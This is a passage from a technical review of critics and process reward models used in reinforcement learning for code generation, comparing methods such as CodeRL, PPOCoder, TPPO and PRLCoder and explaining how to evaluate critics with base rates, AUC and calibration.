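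Even perfect token probabilities would put the blame in the wrong place. Take the earlier example of the program with a wrong index. With only two outcomes, CodeRL's weight for each part would be the probability of failure after it:

| Part of the program | Chance of success, before → after | CodeRL weight | Change in chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the right algorithm | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
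| Uses a wrong index | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| The rest | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

If this program did worse than the baseline, CodeRL would penalise the code after the bug most heavily, because by then failure is certain. The bug itself shows up as a change in the probability of failure from one token to the next, but CodeRL doesn't use that change. In the four-token example, too, the probability of failure jumps at token 3, but token 4 has the largest weight.

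### Two alternatives from 2023

Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*. They trained critics on whole programs, using either a pooled state or the last token's state, and then applied them to every token. The token scores brought no benefit and in many cases made training worse. Gorinski and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between how the critic learns and how the policy uses it. These were preliminary experiments without published figures, so they suggest a risk but don't show how large it is.

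Gorinski and colleagues' own system scores whole programs instead of individual tokens. A small network on top of a frozen copy of the language model predicts the finished program's reward, and every token gets the same advantage, which is the actual reward minus this prediction. Unlike CodeRL's critic, this one keeps training as the policy changes. Its prediction is based on the program being judged, so a perfect critic would predict every reward exactly and every advantage would be zero. Gorinski and colleagues acknowledge that using this prediction as a baseline introduces bias.

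They compared the system with PPO and with their own version of CodeRL, using a 300-million-parameter model and the 374 training problems of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. These are the results on 500 test problems, in per cent:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 15.6 | 40.0 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training | 21.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| PPO | 22.1 | 42.5 | 54.2 |
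| CodeRL's method | 24.2 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Whole-program critic | 25.5 | 45.9 | 58.7 |

The whole-program critic scored highest on all three measures, but its policy also kept training on a replay buffer, a store of correct programs. In a separate test without a penalty for drifting from the original model, removing the buffer cut pass@1 from 25.1% to 24.2% and pass@100 from 56.1% to 45.0%. The buffer may therefore explain the whole lead over CodeRL. CodeRL's method also beat PPO and supervised training in this set-up, so its token weights can't have done much harm there.

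*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) kept the scores for individual tokens but changed how the critic learns them. Its system, PPOCoder, attaches a value function to the policy's own hidden states. The value function's output layer trains on the same kind of single-token state that it later scores, and it keeps learning alongside the policy. The reward uses CodeRL's four returns, adds points for resembling a reference solution in syntax and in how data moves between variables, and includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

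The gain on APPS was negligible. PPOCoder reached a pass@1 of 1.74%, compared with 1.71% for CodeRL in the same table, a difference of one or two problems. Both are below the 2.20% originally reported for CodeRL, but the CodeT5 in that table is also weaker, at 1.30%. On MBPP, without training on it, PPOCoder solved 68.2% of problems within 80 attempts and CodeRL solved 63.0%. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the drift penalty and PPO's more cautious updates, so it is not evidence for better credit assignment. They tested the value function separately on translating Java to Python, where it raised the share of programs that compiled. The reward in that test depended on compiling and resembling the reference, not on unit tests.

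### Value networks in current systems

Current value networks for code mostly follow PPOCoder's approach. For each finished program with result R (1 if it passes the tests, 0 if it fails), training moves the network's prediction V at every prefix towards R. All prefixes of a failed program get the target 0, even those before the bug. The network can learn that an early prefix could still have led to a passing program only if similar prefixes appear in other programs that passed.

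Many systems then use the simplest form of the PPO advantage:

Aₜ = R − V(prefix before token t).

In the example with the wrong index, this gives −0.05 for the choice of algorithm, −0.40 for the wrong index and −0.10 for the rest. All three are negative, as they would be in CodeRL, but the largest penalty now falls on the bug, which lowered the chance of success by 40 percentage points. The difference between neighbouring advantages equals the change in V, so the method depends on estimating those changes accurately.

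Ordinary value networks can fail to predict whether the chance of success rises or falls over the course of a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a PPO critic on mathematical reasoning with a model of 8 billion parameters. The study estimated the true chance of success at nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, by sampling 128 continuations from each point. It then checked whether the critic predicted the direction of change between neighbouring points. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where guessing would give 50%. In one response, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic predicted a slight rise.

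TPPO changes the critic so that it has to represent changes explicitly. By Bayes' rule, a new token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio: how probable that token is in attempts that will succeed, divided by how probable it is in attempts that will fail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log [ p(token | prefix, success) / p(token | prefix, failure) ].

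The TPPO critic therefore outputs one number f at each position and adds them up, so that V = σ(f₁ + … + fₜ), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. It trains on the same final results as before and needs no labels for individual tokens. TPPO also improved a 9-billion-parameter model on code (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Before training | Standard PPO | TPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
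| SciCode | 29.3 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| HumanEval | 94.7 | 93.5 | 96.5 |
| HumanEvalFix | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 73.1 |
| APPS, introductory | 69.1 | 72.3 | 80.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from CodeRL's critic, but it is less clear that better credit assignment caused them. With the policy held fixed, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, which is still close to guessing, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. During training, the gap between the two critics was wider, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. All these accuracy measurements come from mathematics. The code comparison shows that TPPO beats a standard critic, but it has no GRPO run, so whether TPPO also beats training without a critic on code remains untested. On mathematics, with eight attempts per problem,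 TPPO beat GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points on two models, while standard PPO was about a point below GRPO.

The poor record of standard value networks explains why many developers leave them out. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO and describes PPO's value-function term as unnecessary and harmful when the only reward comes at the end. *EVPO* (2026) suggests deciding case by case whether to use a critic, based on its explained variance, which is the share of the variation in final rewards that its predictions account for. A negative value means the predictions add more noise than they remove, and the sign reliably predicted whether the critic helped or hurt.

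Other systems from 2026 keep a critic but limit its influence. In *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026), the policy and the critic learn from the same rollouts, and the policy uses the critic's signal only when that signal agrees with the test results for the current group. This design addresses two weaknesses of CodeRL's critic, which affected every update, however unreliable it was, and stayed fixed while the policy changed. Cao and He report that *ExecuCritic* outperforms GRPO without a critic on eight code benchmarks, with fewer test runs.

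*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its critic on labels for parts of a program, which CodeRL never had. BoostAPR repairs bugs in existing code, and its critic scores each block of edited lines in a patch. If a patch fails, the error trace often shows which edited lines the program was executing, and those lines count as negative examples. On held-out data, the critic's top choice was right 67.3% of the time. BoostAPR turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so they divide the reward but don't shrink it as CodeRL's weights do. Adding this critic raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 38.3% to 40.7%, averaged over three training runs, and on a set of Java bugs from 19.2% to 24.8%. Spreading the same reward evenly over the tokens gave 37.6% and 17.8%. However, the reward that BoostAPR divides is itself a reward model's prediction, so an error in that prediction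 reaches the policy even if the shares are right.

Execution can sometimes locate the fault without a critic. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, run a failed program and a correct reference solution and look for the first point where their behaviour differs. Only the tokens at that point receive the advantage, and the method masks everything after it. It therefore doesn't penalise the code that follows a bug, whereas CodeRL tends to. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@1 by 3.1 points on HumanEval (about five problems) and 1.5 points on MBPP, but training took 18% longer. The method needs a reference solution for every problem, and it can't help when the failed program uses too different an algorithm or is a prefix that doesn't run yet.

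## Scoring each line of an unfinished program

To train a critic that scores prefixes, Dai and colleagues search each program for its first bad line. They use the rule described earlier, which counts a prefix as good if at least one of 20 completions by the policy passes every test.

### Finding the first bad line

The method starts from a finished program that the policy has written. Suppose the task is to count the even numbers in a list, and the policy writes this:

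```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        count += n % 2
    return count
```

Line 4 adds 1 for each odd number, so the program counts the wrong ones. To find the error, the method cuts the program after some line, samples up to 20 completions from the policy and runs them on the tests. A binary search chooses the cuts, which saves testing every line:

| Cut after | Completions | Conclusion |
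| --- | --- | --- |
| Line 3 | One passes every test | Lines 1 to 3 are good, so look later |
| Line 4 | All 20 fail | Line 4 is the first bad line |

Lines 1 to 3 get the label +1, and lines 4 and 5 get −1. Line 5 is harmless in itself, but each label describes the whole prefix up to that line. (Comments get 0, so that the policy gains nothing by padding its code with them.)

The program could still have given the right answer after line 4 if line 5 were `return len(numbers) - count`. If the policy had written that in one of its 20 tries, the search would have accepted line 4, rejected the full program and blamed line 5 instead. The label is therefore good if this policy recovered from this prefix within 20 tries and bad if it didn't, so a bad label doesn't necessarily mean that the code contains a mistake.

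### How reliable the labels are

If one completion passes with probability p, all 20 fail with probability (1 − p)²⁰.

| Chance that one completion passes | Chance of a "bad" label |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

Prefixes with a low chance of success are often mislabelled, and a prefix with a 20% chance almost always gets the same +1 label as one with a 95% chance.

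One such mistake can lead to many, because once the search rejects a prefix, it never tests a longer one and gives every later line −1. Those later labels can be wrong because a policy that has already written the difficult part is often more likely to complete the rest correctly. In the earlier example of the program with a wrong index, a false rejection just before the policy chose the right algorithm would mark that choice as bad.

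The critic R trains on the labels l with a squared-error loss,

minimise Σ ( R(x, y₁ … yₘ) − lₘ )²,

where the sum runs over the labelled prefixes and yₘ is line m. Dai and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and found that squared error worked better. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label. If each prefix had its own 20 completions, that average would be 1 − 2(1 − p)²⁰, which gives these scores for the program with the wrong index:

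| Point in the program | Chance of success | Average label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.05 | +0.28 |
| After choosing the right algorithm | 0.40 | +1.00 |
| After the wrong index | 0.10 | +0.76 |
| End | 0 | −1.00 |

A value function's score would drop most at the incorrect index that causes the bug. This critic's score falls by only 0.24 there and by 1.76 over the code that follows, because a policy with 20 tries can usually still produce a working program after the bug. The critic is therefore a good guide to whether success is still possible, but it is unreliable for finding the point where the chance of success fell most.

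Assigning blame too late in a failed program may matter a good deal. Kumar and colleagues' method gives the whole advantage to the point where the program first diverges from a reference solution, which worked better than spreading the advantage evenly. Most of that gain disappeared when they used a later divergence or a random position instead.

Research on mathematical reasoning has measured these errors. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from sampled completions with human labels of the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions. On problems that the completing model rarely solved, it often failed even from a correct prefix, so the label marked a correct step as wrong. A strong model repaired mistakes on problems that it usually solved, so the label placed the first error too late. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the same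 two errors and says that both occur because the label depends on the policy's later behaviour.

Ding and colleagues partly adjust for the model's ability. For steps near the detected error, they divide the share of completions that succeed by the model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a step that leaves the chance at 5% then scores 1 instead of 0.05. This adjustment and the rest of their noise-tolerant training raised the critic's F1 score for finding errors from 19.9 to 59.1.

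A correction of this kind needs the number of successful completions, but Dai and colleagues' search stops at the first one. Their data therefore doesn't distinguish a prefix that passes once in 20 tries from one that passes every time. The difference matters because *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that under the "any completion passes" rule, the good labels based on the fewest passes are the least reliable.

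A critic can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, since random errors partly average out over similar prefixes. Dai and colleagues give an example of this, apparently without intending to. Their program, which was not in the training data, should find a short password that no string on a list contains. The search located the error at a function header, which can't be wrong in any meaningful way. The critic gave that header +0.87 and the next assignment +0.93, but −0.69 to the condition that checks a candidate password. That condition has its two arguments in the wrong order. This is a single example, and averaging can't remove an error that the policy makes consistently, such as failing every time on a hard problem.

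### Which programs to learn from

A critic trained only on the finished policy's programs would have had few examples of the mistakes that an earlier policy makes, so Dai and colleagues first ran ordinary PPO with a binary test reward and saved four versions of the policy along the way. For Qwen2.5-7B, these came from updates 50, 100, 150 and 200 of about 300. Each version wrote five programs for each of about 30,000 coding problems. The critic started from the value function of this first run and was then trained on the line labels.

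More labels didn't always produce a better critic. Dai and colleagues sorted the programs into those that passed at once, those that failed but had a recoverable prefix, and those where the search found no such prefix. They then trained critics on different selections and used each critic to train Doubao-Lite, an in-house ByteDance model similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the policy's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems.

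| Programs used to train the critic | Number | Lines labelled bad | LiveCodeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9 |
| All except problems where every program was unrecoverable | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8 |
| Only problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9 |
| Only failed programs with a recoverable prefix | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8 |

The same model scored 28.2% when trained on test results alone, without a critic. Three of the four selections lowered that score, and only the last raised it.

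The likely reason is that every line of a program with no recoverable prefix is labelled −1, including lines that only read the input. These labels mostly reflect how hard the problem is for the policy, so a critic can fit them by recognising hard problems, without learning to tell one line from another. A failed program with a recoverable prefix has both good and bad lines, so the critic has to find where the label changes.

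### Line rewards and a head start for the value function

Dai and colleagues used the critic in two ways. First, they used it to give the policy a small reward at the end of each line, in addition to the test result for the whole program. These rewards can distinguish between failed programs as well as between lines, because two programs that fail the tests can receive different line rewards. Second, they used the critic only to initialize PPO's value function, which then kept learning as usual. This could help because the critic has already learned a coarse version of what a value function predicts.

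All numbers are pass@1 in per cent, averaged over ten answers per problem:

| Model | Use of the critic | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| | Value function only | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| | Line rewards only | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | None | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| | Value function only | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
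| | Line rewards only | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| | Both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

With the critic used in both ways, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 27.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, or about 16 more problems out of 612. No setting with a critic scored below the baseline on any of the three benchmarks. The table has no error bars, so this consistency is better evidence than any single difference.

The details differ between the two models. The better starting point for the value function accounts for most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain on LiveCodeBench but none of Doubao-Lite's. Qwen2.5-7B improved mainly on easy problems, from 60.9% to 66.3%, while Doubao-Lite improved on medium problems, from 7.2% to 12.0%, and got slightly worse on easy ones.

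It is also unclear how much the line labels contributed to the head start. The critic began as the value function of a completed PPO run, so a policy that uses it starts with a value function already trained for hundreds of updates. Part of the benefit might remain if the second run simply reused the old value function, but none of the four settings tests this.

The gains came mainly from longer answers. Beyond 100 tokens, Doubao-Lite trained with the critic consistently passed more often than the baseline. On shorter answers, the critic made no difference or slightly lowered the pass rate. Dai and colleagues suggest that on a short program the critic amounts to a biased score for the whole answer, and that the policy already explores such problems well. The pattern also fits the fact that credit is harder to assign in long programs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because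 each policy determines the length of its own answers, so the two policies' long answers may be to different problems.

The critic also seems to have helped the policy find more solutions. Using it in both ways raised the share of training problems solved within 30 attempts by nearly 4%.

### Counting the test runs

Labeling with binary search takes far fewer test runs than testing every prefix, but still many more than getting a single result per program. For a 16-line program, about the average length in this data, testing every prefix with 20 completions would take 320 runs of the test suite. Binary search needs only four or five cuts. A rejected cut always takes 20 runs and an accepted one takes 1 to 20, so a failed program with a recoverable prefix takes between 23 and 100 runs. A program with no recoverable prefix takes 80, and the best selection method then discards it.

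For Qwen2.5-7B, four versions of the policy each wrote five programs for each of about 30,000 problems, or about 600,000 programs. The final training set kept 165,000 of them. Labelling each program took 23 to 100 runs of a test suite, so these 165,000 alone took roughly 4 to 16 million runs. The PPO run itself made 4,096 attempts per update for about 300 updates, so it needed at most 1.2 million test-suite runs, and fewer in practice because some of its prompts weren't about code.

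The critic needed a large number of test runs before the training run, and the policy still had to run every finished program afterwards, so the critic didn't save any test runs. The method also needs an earlier PPO run to supply the saved policies. Dai and colleagues call the process computationally expensive, and found that results kept improving as they collected more labelled programs per problem. They didn't give the baseline a comparable number of extra attempts, so their results don't show that line labels are the best use of that computation.

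### Altering a correct program instead

PRLCoder, introduced in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), labels prefixes by editing a correct reference solution instead of sampling completions. Every prefix of the reference solution counts as good. A second language model then rewrites one line at a time, either changing what the line does or trying to preserve its behavior. The new line replaces the original in the full solution, and the tests run once. If the program passes, the prefix ending in the new line is labeled good, and if it fails, the prefix is labeled bad.

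The procedure produced about 8,400 labelled prefixes from 374 MBPP problems, with at most one run for each. It also locates errors more precisely, because only one line has changed. In the even-number example, changing line 4 to `count += n % 2` would make the program fail, and that line would get the label even if some policy could recover from it.

The label can be wrong because it depends on the reference solution's remaining lines. If the second model changed line 2 to `total = 0`, the program would crash because the later lines still use `count`. The line would get a bad label even though it is a good way to begin. The critic's training data also contains only small departures from reference solutions, whereas a policy's failed programs often take a different approach from the start.

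Any method that labels code by its test results can also mislabel incorrect code as correct when the tests are weak. Dai and colleagues consider it unlikely that incorrect code will pass several unit tests. But Ye and colleagues found that altered lines with real errors could pass the tests in MBPP, which has three per problem, so they had a language model write more tests.

The finished critic labelled 76% of held-out prefixes correctly, where calling everything good would have scored 56%. It recognised 84% of the good prefixes but only 65% of the bad ones, so about a third of the faulty code got through. Ye and colleagues then used it to train CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, and tested the result on 100 MBPP problems with their extended tests:

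| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@80 | Pass@80, long solutions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 18.0 | 60.3 | 50.0 |
| One learned score per program | 20.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeRL's method | 18.1 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| PPOCoder's method | 18.5 | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | 63.8 | 59.6 |

PRLCoder beats PPOCoder's method by 0.2 points with one attempt and by 1.9 points with 80, or about two of the 100 problems. A reward model trained on the same data to score whole programs did better than PRLCoder with one attempt and worse with 80. The largest gain was on long solutions, as in Dai and colleagues' work, but only some of the 100 problems have long solutions.

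BoostAPR, the repair system whose critic divides a reward among edited lines, provides better evidence that label quality matters. Li and colleagues labelled 62% of the edits in failed patches directly from an error trace, 27% by a rougher rule based on which functions appeared in the trace, and 11% with a uniform default. People agreed with 82% of the direct labels and 64% of the rougher ones. The critic raised the repair rate by 3.6 points where direct traces were available and by 1.1 points where only the rougher rule applied. Labelling takes only one test run per patch, but the patch must be complete and have already failed.

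### Larger steps

A line is a convenient unit, but it often means little by itself. Li and colleagues compared several units for dividing the reward in BoostAPR. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair rate was 39.1% with whole blocks of a patch, 40.3% with single statements, and 40.7% with runs of edited lines. Runs of edited lines had a larger lead over single statements on Java bugs, 24.8% to 22.1%, partly because splitting code into statements requires a parser for each language.

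Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, have the critic score the program after each function instead of each line. They point out that scoring every line can mean hundreds of steps for a long program. They prompt the model to write the main function first and put separate operations into helper functions. The label is the share of sampled completions that pass, so it distinguishes a 20% chance of passing from a 95% chance, which Dai and colleagues' labels do not.

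Zhang and colleagues also try to correct the labels during training. They let the critic take one training step on the current prefix labels, then measure its error on finished programs, whose test results are much more reliable. They then shift each prefix label slightly in the direction that would have reduced this error. They assume that a critic that judges finished programs well also judges unfinished ones well, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

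Its measured benefit is small. Zhang and colleagues used the critic to choose among eight finished programs, not to train a policy. The chosen program was correct for 80.9% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems with corrected labels and 80.2% without the correction, a difference of about one problem. Without the division into functions, the figure was 80.1%. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) also scores functions and reports better results with corrected labels.

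For agents that work on whole repositories, the natural step to score is an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains a critic that scores these steps against a written rubric, and uses it both in training and to choose the next action. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) builds process reward models for the same kind of agent as a less resource-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains no process reward model and instead gets process rewards from environments that can branch partway through an attempt. This works because commands can still run in a repository when a repair is half finished, whereas a half-written function can't be run.

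These newer designs do not seem much more accurate than earlier ones, though there are few published figures to compare. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a critic scores the steps a model takes when writing a test to expose a bug. Its scores matched human-verified labels 77% of the time, close to the 76% for PRLCoder's critic on a different task.

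### Scoring the reasoning before the code

Many current models write out their reasoning before the program, and a wrong decision there can doom every line that follows. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, score this reasoning and leave the lines of code alone. A language model writes an explanation of how to solve each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one. The damage might be a factual error, a missing step or a break in the logic. The critic s learns to score the better version b above the worse version w by minimising

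−log σ( s(b) − s(w) ),

where σ turns the difference into a probability.

These labels require no test runs or completions from a policy. They record only which version the language model was told to make worse, so they don't show whether the reasoning leads to a working program. On 219 pairs of explanations that Fan and colleagues checked by hand, the critic preferred the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%.

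ReCode adds the reasoning score to the reward only if the program passes every test. The score can therefore separate attempts when the whole group passes, but it can't help when every attempt fails, which is when line scores should be most useful. ReCode also gives each attempt a single number, so it can't distinguish between lines of the same program.

Despite the critic's modest accuracy, ReCode improved on GRPO with test results alone. Averaged over several benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO and 58.5% after ReCode. On LiveCodeBench, the ReCode-trained model also generated 23.4% fewer tokens than the GRPO-trained one. The same critic helped a model from another family, raising Qwen3-4B-Instruct's LiveCodeBench score from 32.5% to 36.1%.

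Fan and colleagues also combined the reasoning score with CodeRL's four returns for compile errors, crashes, wrong answers and passes. After 400 updates, the four returns alone gave 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, ReCode alone gave 25.3% and the combination gave 27.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, which would mean the highest and lowest results differ by only five problems. They didn't test ReCode with line scores, although line scores can distinguish between failed programs and ReCode's scores distinguish only between programs that pass.

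## Checking a critic before relying on it

An accuracy figure such as the 76% for PRLCoder's critic means little without the base rate, the share of correct programs among those the critic scored. The base rate can be very low on hard problems. CodeT5 solved about 2% of the APPS test problems before CodeRL's reinforcement learning.

### Base rates

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 programs, of which 2% are correct, and a critic labels 75% of the correct programs as correct and 75% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

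| | Critic approves | Critic rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Incorrect programs | 2,450 | 7,350 | 9,800 |
| All programs | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

Only 150 of the 2,600 approved programs are correct, so the critic's precision is 5.8%. Its accuracy is 75%, while a useless critic that rejects every program is 98% accurate.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

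odds of being correct after approval = odds before × (share of correct programs approved / share of incorrect programs approved).

Suppose 2% of a policy's programs are correct, and a critic approves 75% of correct programs and 25% of incorrect ones. The odds that an approved program is correct are then 2/98 × 0.75/0.25 = 6/98, which is a precision of about 6%. Approval triples the odds at any base rate, so the same critic has a precision of 75% if half the programs are correct. A critic can therefore score well on a balanced test set even if most of the programs it approves from a weak policy are wrong.

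Newer models make far fewer such errors, but the base rate still matters. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current language models review 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. With those error rates, if only 2% of a policy's programs were correct, about 65% of the programs the critic approved would be correct. That share could be lower in practice, because Farrag's buggy programs were short functions with a planted defect, and errors in a policy's own failed attempts at hard problems may be harder to spot.

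### Top choice, AUC and calibration

Most critics give a score instead of a verdict. The table shows the scores that two invented critics, X and Y, give to three programs on each of two problems.

| Problem | Program | Test result | Critic X | Critic Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | Pass | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | b | Fail | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | c | Fail | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | d | Pass | 0.8 | 0.9 |
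| 2 | e | Pass | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | f | Fail | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Top-choice selection takes the highest-scoring program for each problem and checks whether it passes. Both critics select a and d, which both pass. A random choice would succeed 50% of the time on average, so each critic has a selection gain of 50 percentage points.

AUC compares every passing program with every failing one, which makes nine pairs here. Critic X scores the passing program higher in all nine, for an AUC of 1.00. Critic Y does so in only five, for an AUC of 0.56, mainly because it scores the correct program e below every failing one.

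Five of those nine pairs compare programs for different problems, which GRPO never does. A critic that only recognises easy problems, like the probe that read only the prompt, can therefore have a high overall AUC and still be useless for GRPO, so it is worth calculating AUC within each problem as well.

Calibration concerns the size of the scores. If a critic gives 0.7 to a large set of programs, about 70% of them should pass. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts programs into bins by score and averages the gaps:

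ECE = Σ (share of programs in the bin) × |pass rate in the bin − average score in the bin|.

Suppose a critic scores 40 programs like this:

| Score | Programs | Passed | Pass rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't make a critic useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a critic can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the average. Nine of the 40 programs passed, so a critic that gives every program 0.225 has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. AUC doesn't measure calibration, since it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if they are all halved.

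The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and result, depends on both how well calibrated a critic is and how informative its scores are. Lower is better. The critic in the table is badly calibrated but informative, and its Brier score of 0.158 is better than the constant guess's 0.174.

AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, which here is the share of patches that are correct. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had one language model inspect a repository and write a checklist for each repair task, and another grade patches against it without running them. The grades predicted the test results with an AUC of 0.886. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, was 0.722. Random scores would get an AUC of 0.5. Their area under the precision-recall curve would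 be about 0.23, because about 23% of the patches were correct.

### When the test result is wrong

All these measures depend on the test results being correct. While replicating an earlier study, Farrag found that its MBPP test code defined the checks but never called them, so 252 buggy programs had "passed". Farrag then examined the supposedly correct programs that reviewers had rejected and found real defects in many of them. With corrected labels, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. The search concentrated on rejected programs, which favours the reviewers, but in 29 of the 39 newly confirmed cases at least one reviewer had already named the defect.

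Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but got a low grade. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed checklist items useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% mistaken or unnecessary. Disagreement between a critic and the tests is therefore weak evidence about which one is wrong.

### Two critics with the same selection gain

The choice of measure can matter a great deal for training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built reward models for agents that repair bugs in code repositories. Each critic takes in the full record of an attempt, including commands, outputs and the final patch, and predicts whether the attempt resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers tested the critics on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench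 Verified.

Two early critics, A and B, had nearly the same selection gain, at +4.7 and +4.5 points. But A's AUC was 0.095 higher and its ECE was about a third of B's. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. When Shum and colleagues used each critic's scores as rewards, the model trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

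Critics X and Y show how this can happen. On problem 2, both critics have an average score of 0.6, and subtracting it gives these advantages:

| Program | Test result | Advantage from X | Advantage from Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | Pass | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| e | Pass | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| f | Fail | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Both critics give d the highest score, but training with Y makes the correct program e less likely and the incorrect program f more likely. Selection depends only on which program scores highest for each problem, while training uses every score.

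It is less clear how much calibration contributed to the collapse. A critic that gives every program the average pass rate is perfectly calibrated, but all its advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. This contradicts Shum and colleagues' mathematical argument that a perfectly calibrated critic gives the same average update as the true results. Their training method standardises scores within each group, as GRPO does, so halving every score would raise the ECE without changing the updates. Calibration errors do harm if they differ between attempts at the same problem, or if the developers add the score to a test result on a fixed scale.

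The two critics also had different training data, though both learned from 20,000 attempts. A's attempts came from several models and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came only from Claude Sonnet 4 and a single dataset, with four failures for every success. The policy being trained was a Qwen model, so B was scoring attempts from a model that wasn't in its training data. The comparison shows that selection gain alone is a poor guide to training, but it can't separate the effects of AUC, calibration and unfamiliar data.

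### What made the scores more reliable

When a critic was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate could be a failed attempt that the critic scored too highly. Selection improved up to about 25,000 examples and only slightly after that. Calibration improved much further. A critic trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of a critic trained on 100,000.

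Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts while keeping the total fixed. They tested each critic on attempts by two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. "Selected" is the percentage of tasks resolved by the highest-scoring of 32 attempts.

| Successes to failures | Selected: Flash | Selected: Max | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max |
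| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

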